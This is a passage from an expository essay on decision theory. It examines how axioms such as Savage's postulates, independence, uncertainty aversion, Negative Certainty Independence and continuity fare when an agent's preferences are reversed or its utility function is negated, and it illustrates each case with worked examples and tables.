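Under P6, a small enough change cannot overturn a strict preference. Savage illustrates a version of this axiom with a coin. Suppose you would rather stake a gain on event C than on event B. You should still prefer C if the bet on B also won whenever a coin produced one particular sequence of heads and tails, provided the sequence is long enough. P6 has one clause for changing the better act and another for changing the worse act. Negating the utility function swaps the better and worse acts, so it exchanges the two clauses, as with Archimedean continuity.

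Savage remarks that the seven postulates together imply the statements we get by reversing every preference sign, and he uses this symmetry to avoid proving some results twice. Testing the postulates one at a time shows that the symmetry does not depend on accepting all seven. For example, someone who rejects P2 because of the Allais choices can keep the other six without favouring u or −u.

Baccelli and Hartmann show that, given P1, P2 and P3 are each equivalent to a rule for reasoning case by case, which brings them closer to the businessman's reasoning. In the rule for P2, we divide the states into finitely many events and consider replacing g with f in one event at a time. If the agent weakly prefers the replacement in every event, it must weakly prefer f to g overall, and if any of these preferences is strict, the overall preference must be too. In the rule for P3, we compare the consequences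 themselves. If f and g each have a single consequence in each event and f's is always at least as good, the agent must weakly prefer f, and strictly prefer it if f's consequence is better in some event that is not null.

According to Baccelli and Hartmann, theorists widely regard P2 as the most contentious requirement for choice under uncertainty, and the requirement to compare consequences state by state as almost beyond dispute. Baccelli and Hartmann are less sure about the second judgment, since one can question whether rationality requires an agent to rank consequences the same way in every state. Both rules define "better" by the agent's own ranking, so the disagreement does not depend on which consequences the agent likes.

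### Why reversal leaves beliefs unchanged

Savage's postulate P4 lets us derive beliefs from preferences. In his example, a person is about to open a brown egg and a white egg. We ask them to name one, and offer a dollar if it turns out to be good. We also promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so only the dollar is at stake. If they name the brown egg, they consider it at least as likely to be good as the white one. P4 requires that their choice should not depend on the prize. Savage concedes that people might not think carefully about a bet for a penny, so he assumes that thinking takes no effort.

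Someone with the reversed preference would rather not have the dollar. Suppose they think the brown egg has a 90% chance of being good and the white egg a 60% chance. They name the white egg, because this makes them less likely to get the dollar. For them, the prize is avoiding the dollar, which they win if the egg they name is bad, so their choice shows that they consider the white egg more likely to be bad. This agrees with the original person's opinion. If we treated the dollar as the prize, we would wrongly conclude that they have more confidence in the white egg.

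The general proof has the same structure. Suppose x ≻ y. By Savage's definition, the agent considers A at least as probable as B if xAy ≽ xBy, and by P4, any other pair of prizes would give the same ranking of A and B. Aᶜ denotes the event that A does not occur.

1. The reversed preference ranks y above x, so y is now the better prize. The agent with this preference considers A at least as probable as B exactly when it ranks yAx at least as high as yBx.
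2. By the definition of reversal, this happens exactly when the original agent has yBx ≽ yAx.
3. Getting y if B occurs and x otherwise is the same as getting x if Bᶜ occurs and y otherwise. So yBx is the act xBᶜy, and yAx is the act xAᶜy. Step 2 therefore says that the original agent considers Bᶜ at least as probable as Aᶜ.
4. The original agent considers Bᶜ at least as probable as Aᶜ exactly when it considers A at least as probable as B.

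Savage leaves the fourth step as an exercise. It relies on the fact, which follows from his earlier postulates, that adding to two events a third that overlaps neither does not change which of the two is more probable. We can therefore compare A with B by ignoring the states they share and comparing the part of A outside B with the part of B outside A. Comparing Bᶜ with Aᶜ reduces to the same comparison, because the part of Bᶜ outside Aᶜ is the part of A outside B, and the part of Aᶜ outside Bᶜ is the part of B outside A.

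This shows that an agent and its reversal agree about which events are more probable, but we also need them to assign the same numerical probabilities. Savage divides the states into n events that are almost equally probable, in the sense that no r of them are together more probable than any r + 1 of them. He then finds the largest number k for which some k of these events are together no more probable than event A. As n increases, k/n approaches a limit, which is the probability of A. The procedure uses only comparisons between events, so it gives both agents the same probabilities. Savage proves that no other probabilities fit the comparisons.

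If an agent maximizes expected utility with utility function u and probabilities P, the reversed preference therefore has utility function −u and the same P. It is a theorem that reversing the preference leaves P unchanged, whereas the negated agent has the same P by definition.

We cannot explain the reversed preference by keeping u and changing the agent's beliefs, even for simple bets. An agent that dislikes money would rather win a dollar if something impossible happens than if something certain happens. If we assumed that it wanted the dollar, we would have to conclude that it considers the impossible event more probable than the certain one, which no assignment of probabilities allows.

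### The two halves of P7

The first six postulates imply that the agent maximizes expected utility when each act has finitely many possible consequences. Savage adds P7 to cover acts with infinitely many. Under the first half of P7, if f is at least as good as every consequence g could have, then f is at least as good as g. Under the second, if every consequence g could have is at least as good as f, then g is at least as good as f. Both halves also apply to preferences given any event. Each half is the swapped version of the other, and Savage's example of an agent that satisfies P1 to P6 but not P7 shows that the two halves are not equivalent.

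In the example, consequences are numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and each number is its own utility. The agent values an act at its expected utility plus a bonus. The bonus is the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of the probability that the act's consequence is within ε of 1. An act whose consequence is certain has a bonus of zero, because that probability is zero once ε is smaller than the distance from the consequence to 1.

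The states are the positive integers. The agent assigns probability 0 to each integer and probability 1/2 to the set of even integers. This is possible because Savage requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many events. Let f yield 0 if the integer n is odd and 1 − 1/n if it is even. Let g be the same except that it yields 1/2 if n is odd.

| Act | Expected utility | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
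| f | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| g | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| any consequence x for sure | x | 0 | less than 1 |

The agent prefers f to every consequence that g could have, so the first half of P7 requires f ≽ g. But the agent values g more than f, which violates this half. The agent satisfies the second half, because if every consequence of g is at least as good as f, then g's expected utility is at least the value of f, and the bonus can only make g better. The same reasoning works within any non-null event.

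Reversing the agent's preferences turns the bonus into a penalty. The new agent considers f worse than every possible consequence of g but prefers f to g, so it satisfies the first half of P7 and violates the second. If a theory included only one half of P7, one of these agents would therefore satisfy it and the other would violate it.

The asymmetry comes entirely from acts with infinitely many consequences. Savage thinks the example depends on probabilities that add up only over finitely many events, and suggests that a theory with a stronger addition rule might need little or nothing in place of P7.

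### Averaging and impartiality

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem, does not separate acts, states and consequences. The agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome learning that they are true. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

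The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the theory's key axiom, averaging. Suppose A and B cannot both be true. If A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B, and if A ∼ B, then A ∼ (A or B) ∼ B. For instance, learning that you have won either a car or a pen is better news than learning that you have won the pen, but worse news than learning that you have won the car. The swap reverses the strict preferences, which gives the same axiom with A and B exchanged, so averaging is sign-invariant.

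Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, notes that averaging alone is too general because it allows rankings that do not come from probabilities and desirabilities. The missing axiom is impartiality. Suppose that A, B and C are mutually exclusive, A and B are equally desirable, and C is more or less desirable than they are. How much C changes the desirability of "A or C" depends on how probable C is compared with A. So if "A or C" and "B or C" are equally desirable, A and B must be equally probable. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result for every suitable C, just as P4 requires a bet to give the same result for every suitable prize. The axiom depends only on whether the agent is indifferent, so negating the utility function leaves it unchanged.

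Reversal preserves beliefs in this theory too. But as a comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out, the agent's preferences do not determine its probabilities unless we add further conditions, such as unbounded utility. Suppose that rain and no rain each have probability 1/2, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. The average desirability is 0, and it is still 0 if the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4 and the desirabilities are 2/3 and −2. More generally, if a proposition that is certain to be true has desirability 0, we can multiply every proposition's probability by 1 + cd, where c is a constant and d is the proposition's desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. This leaves the whole ranking unchanged as long as the factor is always positive.

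Negating the desirabilities in any such description of the agent gives a description of its reversal with the same probabilities, so the same sets of beliefs fit both agents. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0, because otherwise the factor would be negative somewhere, and so the probabilities are unique. If desirabilities have a lower limit but no upper one, c can still be positive, and the probabilities are not unique. Negation turns the lower limit into an upper one and changes the sign of c, but allows exactly the same probabilities.

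## Attitudes to risk and ambiguity

An agent can satisfy independence and still be cautious with money. Suppose €x has utility √x. A fair toss between €0 and €100 has an expected utility of 5, and a guaranteed €50 has a utility of about 7.07, so the agent takes the €50. Its utility function is concave, which means that each extra euro adds less utility than the one before. Negating the function makes it convex. The expected utilities become −5 for the toss and about −7.07 for the €50, so the negated agent takes the toss. Both agents satisfy independence because both maximize expected utility.

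*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) uses the standard definition of risk aversion, under which an agent weakly prefers p to q whenever q has the same average payoff as p but spreads the payoffs more widely. The swap turns this into the definition of risk seeking, so risk aversion is one-sided. But risk aversion is not an axiom of expected utility theory, and an agent that dislikes money need not seek risk. If €x has utility √(100 − x) for amounts up to €100, the agent wants as little money as possible and still prefers a certain €50 to the toss. This is the flipped-outcomes case shifted by €100, and the agent remains risk-averse because flipping the outcomes leaves a concave function concave.

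Concave utility probably does not account for all reasonable caution. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by Matthew Rabin as strong evidence for this. Suppose someone would refuse a fair coin toss to lose €100 or win €110, however rich they were. If concavity is the whole explanation, the utility of an extra euro must fall to at most 10/11 of its previous value every time their wealth grows by €210. These reductions compound, so the person must also refuse a fair toss to lose €1,680 or win any amount, and hardly anyone is that cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory, and several rival theories weaken independence to accommodate it. For agents who follow these theories, negating the utility function may not reverse their preferences.

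### Weighting the probabilities

There is a way of writing expected utility, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains, that makes the first of these rivals easy to state. List an option's possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and let Pⱼ be the probability of getting at least uⱼ. The expected utility is the worst utility plus each possible improvement multiplied by the probability of getting it:

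u₁ + P₂(u₂ − u₁) + … + Pₙ(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Rank-dependent utility replaces each Pⱼ with r(Pⱼ), where r is a weighting function that rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1:

V = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

John Quiggin proposed this formula in 1982 to describe how people choose. Menahem Yaari's "dual theory" of 1987 is the special case in which the agent distorts probabilities but values money at face value (Chambers, Liu and Wang, 2024, *A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions*). In *Risk and rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak uses the same formula, which she calls risk-weighted expected utility, in a theory of what rationality allows. She argues that a rational agent may give special attention to the worst case or the best case.

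If r(p) = p, the agent maximizes expected utility. If r is convex, the agent is cautious and gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probability. With r(p) = p², for example, it values a 50–50 gamble between utilities 0 and 100 at 0.25 × 100 = 25, so it prefers a certain utility of 40.

The reversed preference ranks options by −V. To see what kind of agent has this preference, we can rewrite −V so that it starts from the worst outcome by the new ranking, which has utility −uₙ:

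−V = −uₙ + [1 − r(P₂)](u₂ − u₁) + … + [1 − r(Pₙ)](uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The new agent gets the improvement from −uⱼ to −uⱼ₋₁ whenever the original utility is below uⱼ, which has probability 1 − Pⱼ. It gives this improvement the weight 1 − r(Pⱼ). So its weight for any probability p is

r*(p) = 1 − r(1 − p).

This is the dual weighting function, and applying the formula twice gives back r. For r(p) = p², the dual is 2p − p², which is concave. So the reversed preference is that of a bold agent with utility −u, whereas the negated agent keeps the cautious r.

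| Agent | Utility | Weight on the better outcome | Gamble | Sure thing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | u | 0.25 | 25 | 40 | sure thing |
| Reversed preference | −u | 0.75 | −25 | −40 | gamble |
| Negated agent | −u | 0.25 | −75 | −40 | sure thing |

The original and negated agents rank the outcomes in opposite order, yet both prefer the sure outcome to this gamble. They would do so for any sure outcome with an original utility between 25 and 75. Two expected-utility maximizers with utilities u and −u could never both prefer a sure outcome to a gamble. But two cautious opponents whose utilities sum to zero at every outcome may both prefer settling to tossing a coin.

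The same weighting function, r(p) = p², also permits the Allais choices when nothing, €1 million and €5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

| Option | Original | Reversed preference | Negated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: €1 million for sure | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2: 10% chance of €5 million, 89% of €1 million | 0.990 | −0.990 | −1.190 |
| 3: 11% chance of €1 million | 0.012 | −0.012 | −0.208 |
| 4: 10% chance of €5 million | 0.020 | −0.020 | −0.380 |
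| Choices | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

The reversed preference violates independence just as the original does. But the negated agent chooses options 1 and 3, which is consistent with independence. Its choices differ from the original agent's only in the second pair.

Rank-dependent utility as a whole is not one-sided, because reversing any preference in the family gives another preference in the family, with −u and r*. The version of independence that these theories keep applies only to comonotonic options, meaning that no state is better than another under one option and worse under the other. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2012) explain in *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* that in Yaari's theory one combines only options of this kind. Comonotonic options remain comonotonic when the agent's ranking of outcomes is reversed, so the restriction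 favours neither direction. The further condition that r be convex is one-sided. Theorists also usually assume that utility rises with money. Chambers and colleagues remark that one of their theorems would otherwise admit decreasing utility functions, which they call "undesirable in decision theory". That assumption concerns what the agent likes, not how it weighs probabilities.

### Is caution part of the rule or part of the values?

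The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* distinguishes three responses to the Allais choices: rejecting expected utility theory, calling the choices irrational, or describing the outcomes in more detail until the choices fit the theory. Buchak rejects the theory.

The choice between the first and the third matters for negation. Suppose we redescribe the cautious agent's gamble so that its outcomes are "0 after taking a risk", with utility −25, and "100 after taking a risk", with utility 75. Their average is 25, so the agent still prefers the sure 40, but now it maximizes expected utility. Negating these utilities makes the gamble worth −25 and the sure thing −40, so the negated agent now takes the gamble, as the reversed preference requires. On this description, negation turns the original agent's dislike of being exposed to risk into a liking for it.

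Buchak's *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) treats utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk as three separate components of rational choice. If that is right, we can negate an agent's utilities and leave it as cautious as before, but we can't if caution is itself a preference about outcomes. So to work out how a cautious agent would behave with the opposite values, we first have to settle what its caution consists of.

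### Unknown probabilities

Daniel Ellsberg devised a well-known case in which people are cautious about probabilities they do not know. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, use a version with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either black or red. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the proportions in urn B are unknown. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a named urn has a named colour. People tend to be indifferent between the colours in each urn but to prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability for black in urn B explains this, because black and red would each need a probability below 1/2, and the two must sum to 1.

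In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, the person considers a set of probability distributions and values each bet at its lowest expected utility in the set. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. Suppose the person thinks the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and that winning $100 has utility 100 and winning nothing has utility 0. Bets on urn A are worth 50. A bet on either black or red in urn B could be worth as little as 30.

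Reversing a maxmin preference with utility u gives a maxmax preference with utility −u and the same set of distributions. The reversed preference ranks bets by minus their lowest expected utility. This equals the highest expected value of −u, because the distribution that minimizes the expected value of u maximizes that of −u.

| Agent | Bet on urn A | Bet on urn B | Preferred urn |
|---|---|---|---|
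| Original (maxmin with u) | 50 | 30 | A |
| Reversed preference (maxmax with −u) | −50 | −30 | B |
| Negated agent (maxmin with −u) | −50 | −70 | A |

Neither the negated agent nor the agent with the reversed preference wants the $100. Whichever colour it has to name, the negated agent worries that urn B might make winning likely, while the other agent hopes that the colour will be rare. No set of distributions could make this second agent a maxmin agent with utility −u, because black and red in urn B would both need a maximum probability below 1/2.

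Gilboa and Schmeidler also relate their rule to Abraham Wald's minimax criterion in statistics, which is to minimize the greatest expected loss. If an outcome's loss is −u, Wald's criterion and maxmin lead to the same choices. A statistician who uses losses instead of utilities reverses the sign of the numbers but also minimizes instead of maximizing, so the preferences don't change.

Savage's method of deriving beliefs from bets fails for the maxmin agent. The agent prefers to bet on black from urn A rather than urn B, which implies that it considers black more probable from urn A. If it satisfied Savage's axioms, it would then consider red less probable from urn A than from urn B, but it also prefers to bet on red from urn A. In Weng's terms, its ranking of events is not autodual, because its ranking of two events can conflict with its ranking of their complements. The lowest chance of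 black in urn B is 0.3, and its dual is 1 minus the lowest chance of red, or 0.7, which is the highest chance of black. This is the formula for r* applied to events.

The two kinds of caution are closely related. Schmeidler's result about weights on events implies that, if r is convex, a rank-dependent agent makes the same choices as a maxmin agent whose set contains every distribution that gives each event E a probability of at least r(P(E)). With r(p) = p², the agent treats a fair coin as though its chance of landing heads could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and then assumes the worst, which gives the earlier figure of 25.

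### Liking mixtures

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a preference relation has a maxmin representation if and only if it satisfies five axioms. A sixth, that the agent is not indifferent between everything, makes the set of distributions unique. Most of these pass the swap test. The agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and an act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. Independence holds when the thing the agent mixes in is a constant act, meaning one that gives the same lottery in every state. The exception is uncertainty aversion, an axiom that Schmeidler introduced in earlier work:

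If f ∼ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

For instance, suppose the person tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to name for urn B. The chance of winning is now exactly 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth 50, while each bet alone is worth 30. The swap turns the axiom into the condition that f ≽ αf + (1 − α)g, which is uncertainty seeking. The reversed preference satisfies this condition and violates uncertainty aversion, since under it the mixture is worth −50 and each separate bet is worth −30. The negated agent satisfies uncertainty aversion, because it values the mixture at −50 and each separate bet at −70.

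Full independence implies both uncertainty aversion and its mirror image. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński prove that under independence, any mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as they are. They also prove half of another lemma by reversing the preference and repeating the argument for the first half, which works because their axioms are sign-invariant. We can't reuse an argument this way if we assume uncertainty aversion without its mirror image. If a maxmin agent satisfies both conditions, its set in effect contains a single distribution, so it maximizes expected utility.

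### Liking certainty

Another way to weaken independence starts from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People chose between A, a certain 3,000, and B, an 80% chance of 4,000. They also chose between C, a 25% chance of 3,000, and D, a 20% chance of 4,000. C is equivalent to a 25% chance of getting A, and D to a 25% chance of getting B, so independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. Of 95 people, 80% chose A, and more than half chose both A and D.

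David Dillenberger proposed an axiom in 2010 that allows this pattern and forbids the opposite one. Negative Certainty Independence says that for any lotteries p and q, any sure outcome x and any λ between 0 and 1:

If p ≽ x, then λp + (1 − λ)q ≽ λx + (1 − λ)q.

Under the axiom, a sure outcome that does not beat a gamble will not beat it after mixing has removed the certainty. So someone who chooses the gamble B over the sure outcome A must also weakly prefer D, the mixed version of B, to C, the mixed version of A. Someone who chooses A may prefer either C or D. Reversing the preferences of a person who chose A and D produces a preference for B and C, which the axiom forbids, so the axiom can fail when preferences are reversed. The swapped axiom, Positive Certainty Independence, applies when the sure outcome is weakly preferred to the gamble (x ≽ p). It allows B with C and forbids A with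 D.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues study agents that prefer more money to less and whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. They prove that such an agent satisfies Negative Certainty Independence if and only if it follows a rule they call cautious expected utility. The agent has a set of utility functions, each of which gives a lottery a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that would be as good as the lottery. The agent values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. If the certainty equivalents of a coin toss between $0 and $10,000 range from $3,500 to $4,500, the agent will pay at most $3,500 for it. A sure amount has the same certainty equivalent under every function, so taking the lowest never reduces its value.

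Their example uses two functions, u₁(x) = −exp(−0.0002x) and u₂(x) = x^0.8.

| Lottery | Certainty equivalent under u₁ | Certainty equivalent under u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A: 3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B: 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 |
| C: 25% chance of 3,000 | 598 | 530 |
| D: 20% chance of 4,000 | 583 | 535 |

The original agent compares the lower certainty equivalent in each row and chooses A and D. Reversing its preference gives B and C. If we instead negate both utility functions and keep the cautious rule, the agent prefers less money to more, so the worst certainty equivalent is now the higher one. It compares 3,000 with 3,026 and 598 with 583, and chooses A and D. This agent makes the same two choices as the original, even though it ranks all amounts of money in the opposite order.

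The set of utility functions also shows where the one-sidedness comes from. If an agent prefers one lottery to another only when every function in its set agrees, its preference is incomplete, and negating all the functions reverses it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that cautious expected utility is the only way to complete such a preference by the principle of choosing the sure outcome when in doubt. Reversing the incomplete preference and then completing it cautiously gives the negated agent, whereas completing it first and then reversing it gives the reversed preference, which avoids the sure outcome when in doubt.

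Negative Certainty Independence does not imply risk aversion. If every function that matters in the set is convex, the agent seeks risk and still satisfies the axiom. The caution of rank-dependent utility does not imply the axiom either. The agent with r(p) = p² is indifferent between a sure 25 and a 50–50 gamble between 0 and 100, so the axiom requires it to value a half-and-half mixture of the two at 25 or more. The mixture gives a 25% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 25 and a 25% chance of 100, and the agent values it at only 18.75. Dillenberger proved that a rank-dependent agent satisfies the axiom only if it maximizes expected utility.

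Negative Certainty Independence implies a preference for mixing. If p and q are both as good as a sure x, then λp + (1 − λ)q is at least as good as λx + (1 − λ)q, which is at least as good as x by a second use of the axiom. This preference has the same form as uncertainty aversion. Uzi Segal modelled an ambiguous bet as a two-stage lottery, and *Cautious and Globally Ambiguity Averse* (Evren, 2017) shows that in his model the axiom is equivalent to a strong form of ambiguity aversion.

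Betweenness, a weaker form of independence, favours neither direction. It requires only that a mixture of two lotteries rank between them, which remains true when the ranking is reversed. Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion satisfies betweenness and adds a number β, greater than −1, to expected utility. Outcomes worse than the gamble's overall value count 1 + β times as much as better ones. With β = 1, the 50–50 gamble between 0 and 100 is worth 33⅓, since a shortfall of 33⅓ counted twice balances a surplus of 66⅔. Reversal turns disappointments into pleasant surprises, so it replaces 1 + β with 1/(1 + β), and β = 1 becomes β = −1/2. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report that Gul's preferences satisfy Negative Certainty Independence if and only if β is at least 0. So unless β = 0, that axiom holds for exactly one of the agent and its reversal.

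### Whether a rational rule must be its own dual

Weng argues that a rational decision maker would use an autodual rule, because any other rule leaves out information that its dual could supply. By this argument, most of these cautious agents would not be rational.

The argument has some force against the crudest rules. An agent that considers only the worst outcome is indifferent between a ticket with possible utilities of 0 and 100 and one with possible utilities of 0 and 1. The dual rule depends on the best outcome, so it distinguishes them. But a rule can use all the information without being autodual. An agent that values a bet at 0.7 times its lowest expected utility plus 0.3 times its highest uses both figures, but its dual swaps the two weights. The agent with r(p) = p² also takes every probability into account, and anyone who knows r can calculate r*. At most, Weng has shown that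 an agent should take the good possibilities into account, but not how much weight they should get.

Weng builds an autodual measure from one that is not autodual by pairing it with its dual, and considers one event more plausible than another only if both figures agree. He acknowledges that the resulting ranking is not complete. For example, the lowest and highest chances of drawing black are both 0.5 for urn A, but 0.3 and 0.7 for urn B, so the paired measure does not rank the two events and does not determine which urn to bet on, which was Ellsberg's question.

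For a rank-dependent agent, autoduality means that r(p) + r(1 − p) = 1 for every p. In particular, r(1/2) must be 1/2, so the agent values a fair toss between 0 and 100 at exactly 50. Expected utility meets the autoduality condition, but so does r(p) = 3p² − 2p³, which turns a 10% chance into a weight of 2.8% and a 90% chance into 97.2%. An agent that uses this function violates independence. Weng's requirement would therefore permit some departures from expected utility while ruling out a general tendency towards caution or boldness.

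Buchak defends such a lean. On her view, rational agents may, but need not, care about features of an option as a whole, such as the value of its worst possible outcome, when they choose the means to their ends. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that she accepts maximizing expected utility as sufficient for rational preferences. Her position seems the better one, because a cautious agent can consistently guard against whatever it now considers bad. If its values are reversed, it will guard against a different set of outcomes.

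Buchak's theory permits attention to the best case as well as the worst, so it treats r and r* alike, and an agent's preference is permissible whenever its reversal is. If rationality instead required uncertainty aversion or Negative Certainty Independence, many rational agents' preferences would have irrational reversals. Having utility −u would still be permissible, provided that the agent was cautious about getting what it wanted.

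## Continuity and the existence of a best option

Maxmin agents and agents with cautious expected utility give up independence but keep continuity, the last of the four 1944 axioms. In full, the axiom requires that if p ≻ q and q ≻ r, there are numbers α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, for which

αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.

Decision theorists call this Archimedean continuity. The swap exchanges its two halves, so it is sign-invariant.

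The half with α rules out an r so bad that the agent would settle for q to avoid even the smallest risk of it. The half with β rules out a p so good that any chance of it, however small, beats q. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) describes Maggie, who violates the second condition. She prefers the aquarium to the park and the park to staying at home, but she compares lotteries by their chance of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. She would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for a one-in-a-million chance of the aquarium. With her preferences reversed, she would accept a guaranteed trip to the park to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of the aquarium.

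Maggie and her reversal both violate both halves of the axiom, although Maggie may appear to violate only one half and her reversal only the other. Maggie prefers an even chance of the aquarium or the park to an even chance of the aquarium or home, and prefers either to staying at home for sure. Mixing the first lottery with any chance of staying at home lowers the probability of the aquarium below 50%, which makes the mixture worse than the second lottery. So no α exists for these three options. The same construction works for anyone who satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, so for such agents each half of the axiom implies the other.

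Russell and Isaacs deny that rationality requires Archimedean continuity, and think theorists assume it because it makes the mathematics easier. Whether or not they are right, the axiom only makes it possible to measure preferences with ordinary numbers. An agent can satisfy it, along with the other three axioms, and still face a choice in which no option is best.

### Two halves that change places

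If a menu has finitely many options, any agent with complete and transitive preferences has a best option and a worst one. With infinitely many options, it may have neither. The usual guarantee comes from topological continuity, which concerns small changes to the options themselves, such as a slightly later date or a slightly larger amount. This condition also has two halves:

- Upper semicontinuity: if the options in a sequence are all at least as good as y, and the sequence converges to x, then x is at least as good as y.
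- Lower semicontinuity: if y is at least as good as all the options in a sequence, and the sequence converges to x, then y is at least as good as x.

Upper semicontinuity allows an option to be suddenly better than the options near it, but not suddenly worse. Lower semicontinuity allows the opposite. Negating the utility function turns each property into the other. Neither implies the other here, so a function that has only one of them loses it when negated, even though negation preserves full continuity.

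The upper half guarantees a best option on any compact set. A set of numbers is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The numbers from 0 to 1 form a compact set, but not if we leave out 1, because the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … converges to 1, which is then outside the set.

To see why the guarantee holds, let s be the least upper bound of the utilities on the set, or infinity if there is no upper bound. If some option has utility s, it is a best option. Otherwise, choose a sequence of options whose utilities approach s. By compactness, a subsequence converges to an option x in the set. Every option y has a utility below s, so all options far enough along the subsequence are better than y. By upper semicontinuity, x is then at least as good as y. This holds for every y, so x is a best option. Reversing the preference shows that lower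 semicontinuity guarantees a worst option.

Now let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1, with u(x) = x for x below 1 and u(1) = 0. This agent has no best option, because its utility keeps rising as x approaches 1 but is 0 at 1. The function u is lower semicontinuous but not upper semicontinuous, because its value drops at 1. The function −u jumps up at 1 instead, and it has a maximum of 0, which the negated agent can get by choosing 0 or 1.

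The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a best option to exist. If u dropped suddenly at 1/2 and nowhere else, the agent could still choose 1. A failure of upper semicontinuity removes the best option only if it happens where that option would have been.

### EverBetter Wine

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. A bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever, and its owner must decide when to drink it. Suppose she is immortal and does not mind waiting. Whichever day she chooses, the wine would have been better a day later, but if she never drinks it, she gets no wine. Her preferences can satisfy all four of the 1944 axioms, for example if she assigns utility n to drinking the wine on day n and 0 to never drinking it.

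The negated owner dislikes the wine more the better it gets. Her decision is easy because she can leave the bottle unopened, and if she had to drink it, she would do so on day 1. But negation can also make a decision harder. If the wine gets worse every day without limit and the owner has to drink it eventually, the original owner drinks it at once, while the negated owner has no best day.

In *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models* (1972), Sheldon Ross gives a version with bounded utilities, which he credits to Ralph Strauch. At each stage n, the agent can stop and receive 1 − 1/n, or receive nothing and go on to stage n + 1.

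| Policy | Utility u | Utility −u |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at stage 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop at stage 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stop at stage 100 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Never stop | 0 | 0 |

With u, the agent can get a utility as close to 1 as it likes but cannot reach 1. Choosing the stopping stage at random does not help, since the expected utility is still below 1 and some fixed stage gives more. With −u, both stopping immediately and never stopping are optimal.

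If we represent stopping at stage n by the point 1 − 1/n and never stopping by the point 1, the utility is the function from the earlier example, which equals x below 1 and 0 at 1, restricted to the points 0, 1/2, 2/3, … and 1. As the agent plans to stop later and later, its plans converge to never stopping, where the utility drops to 0.

### Positive and negative dynamic programming

The stopping problem belongs to dynamic programming, the mathematics of choosing in stages. At each stage, an agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent wants a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward. A problem is called positive if no reward is below zero, and negative if none is above zero. Negating the utility function therefore turns every positive problem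 into a negative one. The same theorems do not hold for both kinds of problem, so the two agents are not in mirror-image positions.

The theorems use the optimality equation. Call the least upper bound on what policies can achieve from a state the value of that state. It equals the highest total that any action gives when we add the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state. Ross gives short proofs of two results about this equation, for problems with countably many states and finitely many actions in each:

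- In a positive problem, a policy is optimal if and only if its own expected returns satisfy the optimality equation. David Blackwell proved this.
- In a negative problem, a policy is optimal if in every state it takes an action that achieves the maximum in the optimality equation. Strauch (1966), in *Negative dynamic programming*, proved this.

Ross shows that neither result carries over to the other sign. In the stopping problem, every stage has value 1, but stopping at stage n gives only 1 − 1/n. By the equation, going on is therefore always better, yet an agent that always goes on gets 0. After negation, every stage has value 0. Going on is still better by the equation, and going on forever is now optimal.

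Ross illustrates the opposite failure with a problem that we can picture as a room. At each stage, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or leave permanently for a reward of −1. The policy of leaving at once gives a total reward of −1. Staying one more stage and then leaving also gives −1, so the policy's returns satisfy the optimality equation. But the policy isn't optimal, because staying forever gives 0. If the reward for leaving is 1 instead, the same policy satisfies the equation and is optimal.

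| Test that a policy passes | In a positive problem | In a negative problem |
|---|---|---|
| Its returns satisfy the optimality equation | It is optimal | It may not be, as with leaving the room |
| It always takes an action that the equation favours | It may not be optimal, as with never stopping | It is optimal |

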